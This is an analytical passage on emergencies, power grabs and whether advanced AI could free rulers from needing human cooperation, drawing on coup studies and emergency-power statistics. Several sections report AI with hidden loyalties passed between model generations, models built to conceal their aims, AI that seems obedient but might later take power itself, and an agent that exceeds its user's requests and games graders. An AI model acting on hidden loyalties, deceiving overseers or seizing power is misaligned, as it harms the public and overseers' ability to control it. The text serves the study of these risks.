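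As in Sierra Leone, a failed coup in Turkey led within months to purges and an executive presidency. The elected president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, survived the attempt in July 2016 and declared a state of emergency that lasted two years. The government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree, including thousands of judges and prosecutors. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved constitutional changes that abolished the post of prime minister and put the president in charge of the government.

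Parallels like this make the claim plausible, but they do not show how common the process is. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found that average personalism in dictatorships rose more or less steadily between 1950 and 2010, but that finding does not cover democracies. They also found that new dictators focus more on the security forces than on the party and civilian offices. Elected leaders usually have less to fear from generals than from judges, journalists and rivals in their own party, so there is little reason to expect them to follow the same order.

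### Elections, courts and term limits

Critics of the wider claim can reply that elected leaders still face important constraints, including elections, courts and term limits. Gehlbach and colleagues make a similar point about the models they review, in which dictators and democrats want the same things, such as staying in office, and the crucial difference is how far anyone constrains them.

In the invented example above, a dictator's allies who rebelled and failed got nothing. In a secure democracy, a politician who challenges the leader and loses may miss out on promotion but keeps a seat, a pension and the chance to try again. Suppose that outcome is worth 5 points. If an emergency cuts the chance of success to 40 percent, rebelling is worth 7 points and giving in is still worth only 6. A prime minister who used the emergency to grab power would therefore still face a rebellion, even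 though the same emergency made the grab safe for a dictator.

British politics in May 1940 fits this reasoning. With German forces in Norway, about forty MPs on the government side voted against Neville Chamberlain, and he resigned two days later. His successor, Winston Churchill, gained enormous powers over the country but still depended on a cabinet and a parliament that could remove him.

What politicians lose if they challenge a leader and fail depends heavily on the leader's party. In Democracy Paradox's *Erica Frantz says Personalist Parties are Democracy’s Latest Threat* (2026), Frantz, a political scientist who has studied both dictators and elected strongmen, calls traditional programmatic parties a critical guardrail for democracy. Politicians in a party with its own programme and organisation can have a career after the leader has gone, but those in a party that the leader built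 around himself may have no career without him, so they risk much more by opposing him. If he can also have rivals prosecuted, these politicians are in nearly the same position as a dictator's allies.

Leaders can attack the other safeguards too. In July 2025 El Salvador's legislature, which President Nayib Bukele's party dominates, voted 57 to 3 to allow unlimited re-election. In Turkey, Erdoğan's party lost control of Istanbul in 2019, and in March 2025 police arrested the city's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, the president's strongest rival. Erdoğan could still lose an election, which would explain why his opponents saw the arrest as an attempt to choose who could run against him.

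The reply that democracies constrain their leaders is also partly true by definition. Gehlbach and colleagues note that if a democratic government ignored its high court, democracy would by definition have broken down. A country whose leader escapes every constraint is therefore counted as an autocracy, so it cannot be a counterexample.

The label can also mislead in the other direction, as in Hungary. V-Dem had classed the country as an electoral autocracy for several years, yet voters removed Viktor Orbán in the election of 12 April 2026. Gultasli, introducing an interview about the country's transition, describes Orbán's sixteen years in power as increasingly centralized rule. His government had held emergency decree powers for most of the time since March 2020. Kuehn and colleagues are right that the label alone would not have predicted his defeat. But that defeat depended on an election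 he could lose, and Xi faces no comparable election.

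## The view that advanced AI frees rulers from needing other people

Orbán and Xi have both relied on large numbers of people to carry out their orders. Soldiers, police officers, tax officials and engineers do the work that rulers cannot do alone, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. Several writers now argue that AI could end this dependence. If machines can do these jobs and will obey whoever controls them, a ruler needs fewer people to cooperate. The argument applies to democracies and autocracies alike, since both have always depended on human labour.

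Scarry's case against nuclear weapons rests on a similar idea, that a president who needs only a handful of officers to start a war can do so without anyone else's consent. But nuclear weapons cannot police a city or collect taxes, so even a ruler with thousands of them still needs many people to run the state. Advanced AI could in principle do that work too.

The earlier example of a ruler and his allies shows how much this might matter. The allies resisted a grab that cut their power from 10 points to 6 because rebelling, with a 70 percent chance of success, was worth 7. If an automated force cuts that chance to 10 percent, rebelling is worth only 1 point, and the ruler can take almost everything they have. In the same example, politicians in a secure democracy kept 5 points even if they challenged the leader and lost. With a 10 percent chance of winning, they would also give in, because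 a challenge is worth 5.5 points and giving in is worth 6. This assumes the leader could use the automated force to ignore a lost vote, which no democratic leader can do with human soldiers who would object.

### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the argument most fully in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They ask whether a small group, or even one person, could seize power with AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Such AI would have to be far more advanced than the systems that existed when they wrote in April 2025, but they note that many researchers thought this plausible within five or ten years. They identify three risk factors.

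One risk is AI that openly obeys a single leader. A head of state can demand that military AI follow his orders because he is the formal commander of the armed forces. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a tense rivalry hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The builders train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations. Telling them to put the law first would only partly help, because officials disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis. Commanders may also dislike having a machine that can overrule them.

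Emergencies make rulers more likely to replace people with AI. Forethought expects war, or the threat of it, to lead militaries to rush AI into use, and thinks a pandemic or natural disaster might prompt a head of state to bring in AI under emergency powers with little oversight. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that decision-makers under pressure in smaller wars will give AI systems riskier permissions, such as the ability to issue commands. Even if an emergency lasted only a few weeks, a government that had replaced its officers with AI could not quickly reverse the change.

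Another risk factor is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI developers. If AI systems take over most of a developer's research, its chief executive could order them to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation could pass that loyalty on to the next, and an army could eventually buy one of these systems. Researchers have already built models that conceal their aims, but in 2025 Forethought considered the deception basic and easy to discover. Whether inspectors could catch more sophisticated deception depends on the quality of their tools and their access to the developer's systems.

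The remaining factor is exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's, which would be dangerous even if no army or ministry used AI. Forethought expects fewer developers to stay at the frontier as costs rise, and thinks a government might merge the remaining ones into one project. It also expects fewer people within each developer to have access. There are good safety reasons to keep a dangerous capability from the public and most employees, but the people who run the company, or the officials who oversee it, may be able to exempt themselves, which would leave the most powerful systems with a handful of people.

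These factors reinforce each other, since somebody with exclusive access to the best AI is better placed to create the two kinds of loyalty. A plotter would not need to control a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. Established democracies are also at risk. Their main protection against military coups is that soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, and a government that replaced its soldiers with AI would lose that protection. A new ruler could also replace the supporters who had helped him with AI, so the ruling coalitions that restrain ordinary dictators might never form.

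*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power, and adds that a country or company with a temporary lead might make that lead permanent.

The transition is a difficulty for this argument, because the people the machines would replace are still in their jobs until the machines arrive. A general who would refuse to join a coup might also refuse to hand the army over to robots that obey only the president. Forethought replies that each step can look reasonable when a rival is automating too, and that others may dismiss warnings of a coup as speculation. Svolik's model makes that reply more plausible, since allies who cannot see exactly what a ruler is doing often let small encroachments pass. But Forethought's scenarios are hypothetical. In one, a popular president automates the executive branch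 while officials resign and the press protests, and he wins because the courts let him proceed, which real courts might not do.

People could also lose their leverage without anyone plotting to take it. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving its author's views rather than the company's, imagines firms that work better without human employees or managers, so competition pushes owners everywhere to hand over control. The author is unsure who would benefit, but one possibility is that a few people would hold extraordinary power. Tilly's account of why European rulers granted rights implies that a government drawing most of its revenue from automated firms would have less reason to keep granting them.

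### How the number of helpers matters

The number of helpers matters because each additional one is another person who could refuse. If one refusal is enough to stop a plot and each helper independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all n helpers agree is 0.95^n. That chance is about 0.6 percent for a plot that needs 100 helpers and about 77 percent for one that needs 5.

Real people do not decide independently. Soldiers watch other units, and many will join a coup they expect to succeed and avoid one they expect to fail. When the French generals seized Algiers in 1961, conscripts heard de Gaulle's appeal on their transistor radios, and that single broadcast led thousands of them to refuse to follow their officers at the same time.

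Suppose the general mood favours the plotters nine times out of ten, and each helper then has a 1 percent chance of refusing. One time in ten the mood is against the plotters, and each helper has a 41 percent chance of refusing. The average chance of refusal is still 5 percent, but the results are very different.

| Helpers needed | Chance that all agree if they decide independently | Chance that all agree if a shared mood affects them |
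|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 33% |
| 20 | 36% | 74% |
| 5 | 77% | 86% |

Cutting the number of helpers from 100 to 5 makes success about 130 times as likely in the independent case, but less than three times as likely in the other. Large plots are therefore easier than the simple calculation suggests, and there is plenty of historical evidence for this. Stalin's police, for example, found the many willing people they needed to carry out the executions of 1937 and 1938. The calculation also doesn't account for plotters choosing people they trust and replacing some of those who refuse. However, someone who refuses and reveals the plot can do far more damage than someone who merely stays at home.

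AI helpers would act alike even more than people who share a mood. Thousands of copies of the same model will tend to respond to the same order in the same way, so the whole workforce is likely to obey or refuse a plotter together. If the developer has trained the model to refuse illegal orders and the training holds, every copy will refuse, which no one can count on from a human army. The number of helpers would then matter much less than who trained the model and what they trained it to refuse.

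### Rozenshtein's lawful route

Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that an American president could use AI to gain unprecedented power within existing constitutional doctrine. He describes five mechanisms and argues that the necessary tools already exist or will within a few years.

Rozenshtein begins with emergency powers. American courts have usually deferred to presidents in emergencies, so in his view the real limit on these powers was that emergencies were rare and short. AI would remove that limit because hostile states could use it to attack power grids, banks and water systems repeatedly. He imagines a president who responds to one such attack by using AI to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues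 and is ready for the next emergency, as rent controls persist in Higgs's ratchet.

Rozenshtein's account of the past is too simple. By his own count, more than 40 national emergencies were in force in the United States when he spoke, and Truman's Korean War emergency outlasted the fighting by more than twenty years. But the period of acute fear, when legislators and judges are most reluctant to say no, has usually been short. Frequent attacks might prolong it, but people might also get used to them, as Lasswell thought they would get used to war scares that never led to fighting. Judicial deference is also less reliable than Rozenshtein suggests. In October 2025 he cited President Donald Trump's tariffs as an example of emergency power, and the Supreme Court ruled against them a few months later.

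The next mechanism is perfect enforcement. Governments have never had enough staff to punish every offence, so police and prosecutors choose which cases to pursue. Legislators know this and often set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials will ignore minor violations. If AI could find every overstayed visa and mistake on a tax return, a president could order officials to punish them all and say he was only carrying out the law. The result would be far harsher than legislators intended.

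Rozenshtein also fears what he calls information dominance. The US Constitution restricts the government's power to censor people, but the courts have put no limit on how much the government itself may say. With AI, a president under investigation could send each voter different messages, and so many of them that few people would hear from anyone else.

In national security, outsiders cannot see what the government is doing. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this problem a "double black box", because secrecy rules surround AI systems that even their designers cannot fully explain. In Rozenshtein's example, a military AI detects a foreign system probing the electrical grid and disables the attacker's networks within three minutes, under rules approved beforehand. Congress learns of it from the news. The president also learns of it only afterward, so the example does not show power moving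 to the president. It is more like Eisenhower's decision to authorize some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, which also gave up control for speed.

The last mechanism is control of the government's own staff. No president can supervise almost 3 million employees or form an opinion on more than 20 or 30 major issues. An AI trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts could check every memo and draft rule against what he would probably want, including on subjects he has never considered. Rozenshtein calls the result a "unitary artificial executive", after the legal theory that the president must control the whole executive branch. Of the five mechanisms, only this one directly increases personalism, because it determines who within the executive decides. The other four (emergency powers, enforcement, messaging and secrecy) increase what the executive can do.

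Some of this has begun on a small scale. In early 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, used an AI model made by Meta to sort the replies. A senior Pentagon official also wants staff to use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. That strategy is a published document, but the same software could check actions against one man's wishes instead.

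### Evidence from surveillance and policing

The best-known evidence on AI and repression comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economist Martin Beraja and three co-authors, matched records of local unrest in the 2010s with government purchases of facial recognition systems. It found that local authorities bought more systems after unrest and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also developed more software afterward, including products for commercial customers, so repression and innovation reinforced each other. In later work, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import facial recognition from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest.

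In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against pandemic controls, even though surveillance cameras were almost everywhere. Police later used phone data and facial recognition to trace some of them, but the government dropped most of the controls within weeks. The technology seems to have helped police find individuals more than it helped them prevent sudden nationwide protests.

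This research concerns whether citizens can protest, not whether officials can refuse an order. Chinese police still had to go to people's homes. The research supports the claim that AI makes repression easier, but it provides little evidence on whether a ruler can do without the police.

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) looked at how governments use AI in six places: the United States, Britain, Amsterdam, Israel and Gaza, Moscow, and the Chinese region of Xinjiang. They found no clear pattern by regime in the features that make repression easier, though they had expected sharp differences between democracies and autocracies. None of these uses required especially capable AI. In Xinjiang, the authorities monitor Uyghurs with advanced cameras and vast amounts of personal data, but the system uses simple rules to mark people for detention.

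A system built for one purpose can easily be used for another. Moscow introduced Sfera to let metro passengers pay with their faces. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people over protests, and some former protesters reported being arrested pre-emptively just before major holidays. Russian law exempts the police and security services from its limits on biometric data. In the United States, cameras from the company Flock Safety record number plates for businesses and neighbourhood associations as well as the police. This mix of users makes it hard to say who is responsible for misuse, and federal agencies have got around state laws through informal data sharing.

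Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected militants as targets, is the most troubling case for the idea that people can refuse. The military says that analysts verified each target. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one and confirmed only that the person was male. They could have objected, but such a quick review gave them little basis for doing so. Software can weaken human checks in this way long before it is good enough to replace the people who make them.

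Three of the six systems (Xinjiang's, Gaza's and Flock's cameras) followed a security crisis, which fits Forethought's view that crises lower resistance to AI. But six hand-picked cases cannot show how common such abuses are. Sania and colleagues also looked for features that enable repression and left those that restrain it for later work, which may partly explain why they found no pattern by regime. Amsterdam's is the only one of the six governments known to have formally shut its system down. It dropped a tool for detecting welfare fraud after audits found bias against some groups of applicants.

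### What officials do besides obey

DOGE came closer than any of these systems to testing whether AI can replace officials. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that speculation about superhuman AI helped inspire DOGE. Someone close to DOGE told one of them that firing large numbers of experts would not harm national security, because AI would make most of their jobs unnecessary in 2026. By their account, DOGE gave AI many open-ended tasks, which it often did very badly.

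Farrell and Shalizi reject the premise that AI can simply take over officials' work, because it assumes that a bureaucracy only passes orders down from the top. Officials at every level also have to choose between goals that nobody can measure on a single scale. In the 1930s, for instance, the American agency that ran public works had to balance immediate help for the unemployed against stimulating the economy. An AI system can answer such a question, but there is no agreed way to tell whether the answer is right, and so no clear way to train the system to do better.

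They also doubt that AI would give a ruler a clear view of what his subordinates are doing. Chinese leaders once judged provincial officials by economic growth, and the officials learned to manipulate the figures. If leaders rely on AI summaries instead, officials can write their internal documents to get favorable summaries. Repression makes the problem worse because frightened people hide what they think, which leaves the government with less data for predicting protests. A model trained to avoid awkward subjects may also leave them out of its reports to the ruler. Under Mao, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took crops that people needed to live on, and more than 30 million starved.

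This argument is a strong reply to anyone who expects a government to run smoothly without people. It is less reassuring about coups, because holding a capital for a week takes much less judgment than running a welfare programme. A ruler can also govern badly and keep power, as Mao did until he died in 1976.

AI in government also does not have to serve the person at the top. Farrell's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, contrasts DOGE with reformers who want to free officials from red tape and let them respond to the public. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that AI could improve record-keeping and reduce corruption, and suggests that its effect on institutions depends on whether it supports human oversight or replaces it.

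### Slow adoption

Other critics accept that AI will become extremely capable but question the premise that governments will quickly put it in charge of armies and ministries. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) maintain the main argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects appear. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators change how they work.

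Armies are also cautious and have long procurement cycles. If replacing soldiers took twenty years, several elections would pass, and legislators and officers would have many chances to object. Kapoor and colleagues add that AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Holding a country after a coup is also a highly open-ended task.

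But much of the delay in adopting AI comes from procedures that governments can skip in an emergency, and Forethought's scenarios depend on governments skipping them. A plotter might also need only a few automated units. Some uses of AI need very little institutional change, as when DOGE ran thousands of employees' replies through a model that anyone could download. Slow adoption offers even less protection against a developer that keeps its strongest systems to itself, because nobody else has to adopt anything.

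### Rivals with nearly the same models

Critics of the premise of exclusive access point to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading proprietary models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the typical gap at about four months in September. If the gap stays this small, opposition parties, journalists and other governments will have access to systems nearly as good as a plotter's. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

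These figures compare open models with models that companies have released. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, so the gap between the models available to the public and those available to a developer's own staff is larger. A three-month lead might matter much more if AI greatly accelerates AI research, as Forethought expects. A downloaded model is also of limited use against a rival with a hundred times as much computing power.

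Open-weight models do nothing to stop a government from giving an army of robots the wrong orders, and they may even take away the developer's ability to refuse. Rozenshtein points out that Meta had no way to refuse when DOGE used one of its models, because Meta had already released it. A company that runs its models on its own computers can at least try to refuse.

### Agents that do not do as they are told

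Whether AI obeys better than people do is also far from certain. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is very bad at working out what its user wants. He adds that it tends to do more than the user asked for and to aim for whatever an automated grader will score highly. This is one writer's judgment of one model, but a plotter would have good reason to worry about such tendencies.

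If a plot has 100 steps, an AI agent has a 5 percent chance of getting each one wrong, and any mistake ruins the plot, it will succeed only 0.6 percent of the time. The plotter would have the same odds with 100 people who each had a 5 percent chance of refusing. In practice, though, he could rehearse, check the agent's work and retry many of the steps. Unlike a person who refuses, an agent that misunderstands an order is not objecting to it and may not warn anyone.

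Forethought agrees that obviously unreliable AI would discourage people from attempting a coup. It worries more about AI that seems obedient but has aims of its own. Such a system might help someone seize power and later take it for itself, so its hidden disloyalty would not prevent the coup.

Developers are also trying hard to fix unreliability. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said upcoming releases would prioritize making the models nicer to work with. An AI agent that always understood and did what its user wanted would be a better product for almost everyone. It would also be more useful to a president planning to ignore the courts, unless its developer had taught it when to refuse.

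## Whether emergencies damage democracy and whether power is given back

Forethought and Rozenshtein both expect future emergencies to help leaders who want more power. Researchers can check how often past emergencies did so, because governments have declared hundreds of them since the 1970s and V-Dem scores democracy in nearly every country for every year. How often emergencies helped such leaders depends heavily on what caused the emergency.

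### Democracies under a state of emergency

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, ran the first statistical test of whether democracy is more likely to decline under a state of emergency. They combined V-Dem's scores with two sources on declared emergencies for 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. In their summary for Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they report 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down. A few democracies ended suddenly, for instance in a military coup, but in most cases elected rulers gradually weakened the constraints on their power. After controlling for economic development, inequality and other factors, they found that decline was 59 percent more likely under a state of emergency than without one.

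Their revised version, *Autocratization by Decree*, which *Comparative Politics* accepted in 2020, gives a figure of 75 percent. Both versions cover the same number of countries and the same period, so the rise presumably comes from revised data or a different statistical model. Because the estimate changed this much between versions, it is safer to say "substantially more likely" than to cite an exact number.

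Both figures are also relative increases. If a democracy has a 4 percent chance of declining in an ordinary year, a 59 percent increase makes it 6.4 percent and a 75 percent increase makes it 7 percent. Most democracies under an emergency would still not decline that year. Lührmann and Rooney also report that when a substantial decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed in 86 percent of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often democracies collapsed after similar declines with no emergency.

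### Cause or symptom

A leader who already plans to weaken the courts and the press has a good reason to declare an emergency, so the decline in democracy that follows might have happened anyway. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this in 2019, comparing an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and also make it worse.

An invented example shows how misleading a simple comparison could be. Suppose emergencies do no harm, but leaders determined to weaken democracy declare them more often. Such leaders govern in 100 of 1,000 country-years. Democracy declines in 20 percent of those years and in 3 percent of years under other leaders, with or without an emergency.

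| | Years under an emergency | Declines | Years without one | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders bent on weakening democracy | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Other leaders | 200 | 6 | 700 | 21 |
| All leaders | 250 | 16 (6.4%) | 750 | 31 (4.1%) |

Emergencies have no effect on democracy in this example, yet decline looks 55 percent more likely under one, which is close to the actual 2019 finding. Controlling for wealth or inequality would not fix the problem, because no dataset records what leaders intend.

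Political turmoil may also cause both the emergency and the decline. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that major government crises, riots and revolutions were the domestic events most likely to trigger a state of emergency, and any of these can damage a democracy even if no emergency is declared. Emergency measures such as banning rallies or censoring newspapers also lower a country's democracy score directly, so part of a measured decline may reflect only those measures and disappear when the emergency ends.

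The order of events can help separate these possibilities. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examines South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, which had been stable democracies for at least 15 years before they declined. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez began dismantling the constitutional order as soon as he took office in 1999, and in Hungary and Turkey the decline began years before the emergencies that sped it up. Emergencies in these countries look more like tools used to further the decline than its original cause.

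They were useful tools, though. In 2018 India's national government took direct control of the state of Jammu and Kashmir under the constitution's emergency provisions, and the next year it effectively ended the state's autonomy. That step needed the state government's agreement, which under direct rule could be given by a governor the national government had appointed. The institute chose all five countries because their democracies had declined, so its study cannot show how often emergencies lead to decline. The institute acknowledges that many democracies have gone through emergencies without breaking down.

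### Emergencies that begin with a flood or an earthquake

Researchers can learn more about cause and effect from natural disasters because leaders cannot arrange them. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies that governments declared over man-made domestic events were associated with democratic decline, but natural disasters were not. Abuse was less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

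Disasters may even open up politics for a while. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) looked at 170 countries between 1960 and 2019 and found that freedom of expression and civil society participation improved briefly after a disaster, while elections did not change. After the 1985 earthquake in Mexico, for example, public anger at official incompetence and corruption forced the ruling party to recognise opposition groups, which then played a large part in the recovery. Mexico was authoritarian at the time, and a secure democracy has less room for this kind of improvement.

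Rydén and colleagues also compared emergencies by cause. Democratic institutions weakened after governments declared emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest, did not change after emergencies over terrorism, and mostly improved after emergencies over natural disasters. Lührmann and Rooney's average combines emergencies with these different outcomes, so it is hard to apply to any particular one.

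Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2024), in *Climate Change, Political Conflict, and Democratic Resilience*, studied 97 democracies and found that democratic decline was almost 1.5 times as likely when the number of floods, storms, droughts, landslides and wildfires over three years was one standard deviation higher. They argue that a government can cope with one flood, but that repeated disasters exhaust its money and its citizens' patience. People then protest, and the government responds with repression and prolonged states of emergency. The data fit each of these steps, although the analysis cannot rule out that something else caused both the emergencies and the decline.

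Beacham and colleagues' main result is more consistent than it first appears with the evidence that emergencies declared over conflict do the most damage. It concerns poorer electoral democracies in which disasters pile up and turn into political conflict. The result did not hold in high-income countries or in liberal democracies, and the researchers do not claim that a single disaster threatens a democracy.

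Declaring an emergency therefore seems to do little lasting harm on its own. But disasters are an imperfect test of what happens in a political crisis. A flood usually affects part of a country, and everyone can see when it is over. During mass protests, the government is often suspending the rights of its opponents, and it has a reason to say that the danger continues.

### Whether more power saves lives

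The main defence of emergency powers is that they help a government protect people. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested this on natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, using up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries. Each observation covers one country in one year when disasters affected at least one person in a thousand. They asked whether the number of deaths varied with the emergency powers in a country's constitution, after allowing for the number of people affected, the country's income, population, form of government and region, and the previous year's deaths.

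They used the two halves of their Index of Emergency Powers separately. One half, which measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, had no clear relationship with deaths overall. The other measures the powers a government gains by declaring one. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more of these powers, the opposite of what their defenders would hope. The ability to suspend rights accounted for most of this result.

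Bjørnskov and Voigt did not expect this. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for other aims. Where constitutions granted more power, serious disasters brought more violations of basic rights such as freedom from torture, as well as more conflict, regulation and spending. They add that a government with wide discretion may hinder private relief efforts.

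The pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which fits this explanation badly. If abuse of emergency powers were causing deaths, those deaths should be concentrated in countries that had activated the powers. However, the estimates for declared emergencies are much less precise, so the study could have missed a real difference.

Broad emergency clauses may instead be typical of governments that would protect their people badly anyway. A ruler who gave himself the power to suspend every right may also tolerate unsafe buildings and neglect remote villages. The study mainly compares countries, and constitutions seldom change, so it cannot easily separate the effect of a clause from that of the kind of government that wanted it.

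Bjørnskov and Voigt also checked whether disaster-prone countries write broader clauses because they need them, and found almost no correlation between the share of people affected by disasters and either half of the index. The death counts are a further weakness because they depend partly on governments. A government that can censor the press may hide some deaths, in which case the true relationship would be stronger than the measured one. A government that fails to register everyone who lost a home would make its disasters look deadlier than they were.

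The study is therefore weak evidence that emergency powers cause deaths, but it counts against the claim that granting more of them saves lives. It does not show that governments should act slowly, because officials can order an evacuation under an ordinary civil protection law while parliament sits and newspapers report freely. Presidential democracies, which give executive power to one elected person, lost fewer people than other countries, so a single decision-maker may help even if the power to suspend rights does not.

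### How fast countries recover

Higgs's ratchet predicts that government power falls only part of the way back after a crisis. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, measured how long countries took to regain their earlier civil liberties and institutional quality after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very quickly. Countries with certain political characteristics took very long, and some may never have recovered. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency.

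So emergencies do not always produce a ratchet. Many countries give the power back, at least as far as these measures can detect. The link with constitutional powers also somewhat supports the legalists' faith in rules written in advance. But the doubt about the disaster study applies here too, since countries with broad emergency clauses may recover slowly for unrelated reasons.

These results don't refute Higgs, partly because he compares government power with its earlier trend, whereas Bjørnskov and Voigt compare each country with its level before the emergency. For example, a country might score 0.60 for civil liberties and be improving by 0.01 a year when an emergency pushes it down to 0.52. If it is back at 0.60 four years after the emergency began, it has regained its earlier level but is still 0.04 below the 0.64 it would have reached on its earlier trend.

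They also measure different things. A country can regain its civil liberties while keeping the kind of economic control Higgs has in mind, such as a wartime price control. A single lasting power may also not show up in broad scores. France's 2017 law made several emergency powers permanent, yet the country kept its elections, courts and opposition parties. The evidence fits a ratchet effect limited to particular laws in some countries better than one that steadily expands every government's power.

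### The pandemic

Covid-19 reached almost every country within a few months, and leaders could not choose when it arrived. This makes it the largest natural comparison of emergency government available. The comparison is imperfect because there were hardly any unaffected countries to compare against and leaders could still choose how to respond.

*Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, April 2020) used V-Dem's network of experts to rate countries' risk of democratic decline. It rated 48 countries as high risk, 34 as medium and 47 as low. Another 25 were closed autocracies, which had little democracy left to lose. The ratings were based on nine kinds of violation, such as new executive powers with no time limit or oversight, discriminatory measures and restrictions on the media. One severe violation was enough for a high rating, and a lesser one meant medium risk. Countries whose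 democracy was already in substantial decline moved up one risk level.

The ratings mainly reflected what governments had done in the first weeks and were less a forecast of what would follow. V-Dem's annual report in March 2021 found that nine democracies had committed major violations of international standards during the pandemic and 23 had committed moderate ones. It described the direct effect on democracy scores in 2020 as limited but warned that the longer-term effects could be worse.

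Governments also declared fewer emergencies as the pandemic went on. According to International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022), as many as 93 countries were under a state of emergency in March 2020, but the average during the second, third and fourth waves was 51. Some governments had moved the same restrictions into ordinary law, so the decline does not prove that governments gave up their powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that some of the declared emergencies were unlawful.

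Elections are another rough check. In April 2020 Lührmann and colleagues listed the United States, Poland, Turkey and the Czech Republic among 26 countries already in substantial democratic decline, which put each at medium risk or higher under their rules. Voters still removed the American president in 2020, the Czech government in 2021 and the Polish government in 2023. Hungary came much closer to what the researchers feared, because its government kept using decree powers for years, first over the pandemic and then over the war in Ukraine.

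The pandemic provides a second test of whether concentrated power saves lives. V-Dem researchers compared violations of democratic standards with reported Covid-19 deaths and found no relationship. Governments that break democratic standards may also be more likely to hide deaths, so again the official figures probably understate their death tolls. The result is not evidence against lockdowns themselves, because a government could impose one with a time limit, parliamentary oversight and a free press.

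Some American states took back more power than their governors had gained. Pennsylvania's governor could renew a disaster declaration every 90 days, and the legislature needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto if it tried to end one. In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that a declaration expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and a simple majority of legislators can end it sooner. Kentucky's legislature overrode a veto that year to limit many emergency orders to 30 days, and Ohio's overrode one to give itself the power to end an emergency after 30 days. Michigan repealed a 1945 law that had let the governor declare emergencies with no time limit, after the state's supreme court had struck it down. New York's legislature withdrew the extra powers it had given Governor Andrew Cuomo a year earlier.

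In Pennsylvania, Kentucky and Michigan, Republican legislatures were restraining Democratic governors, so party rivalry explains much of what happened. It cannot explain Ohio, where Republicans held both branches, or New York, where Democrats did, though scandals had badly weakened Cuomo by then. Under the ratchet theory, governors should have come out of the crisis with more emergency power than before, but those in Pennsylvania, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan came out with less.

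### When renewal becomes routine

In *The Hemisphere of Exceptions*, Tobin (2026) argues that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean increasingly use emergency powers to manage lasting problems, above all organised crime. Legislatures get used to renewing the powers instead of debating alternatives, courts become more deferential, and presidents begin to treat emergency powers as an ordinary tool. Tobin thinks the pandemic contributed to this by getting both governments and the public used to rule by decree.

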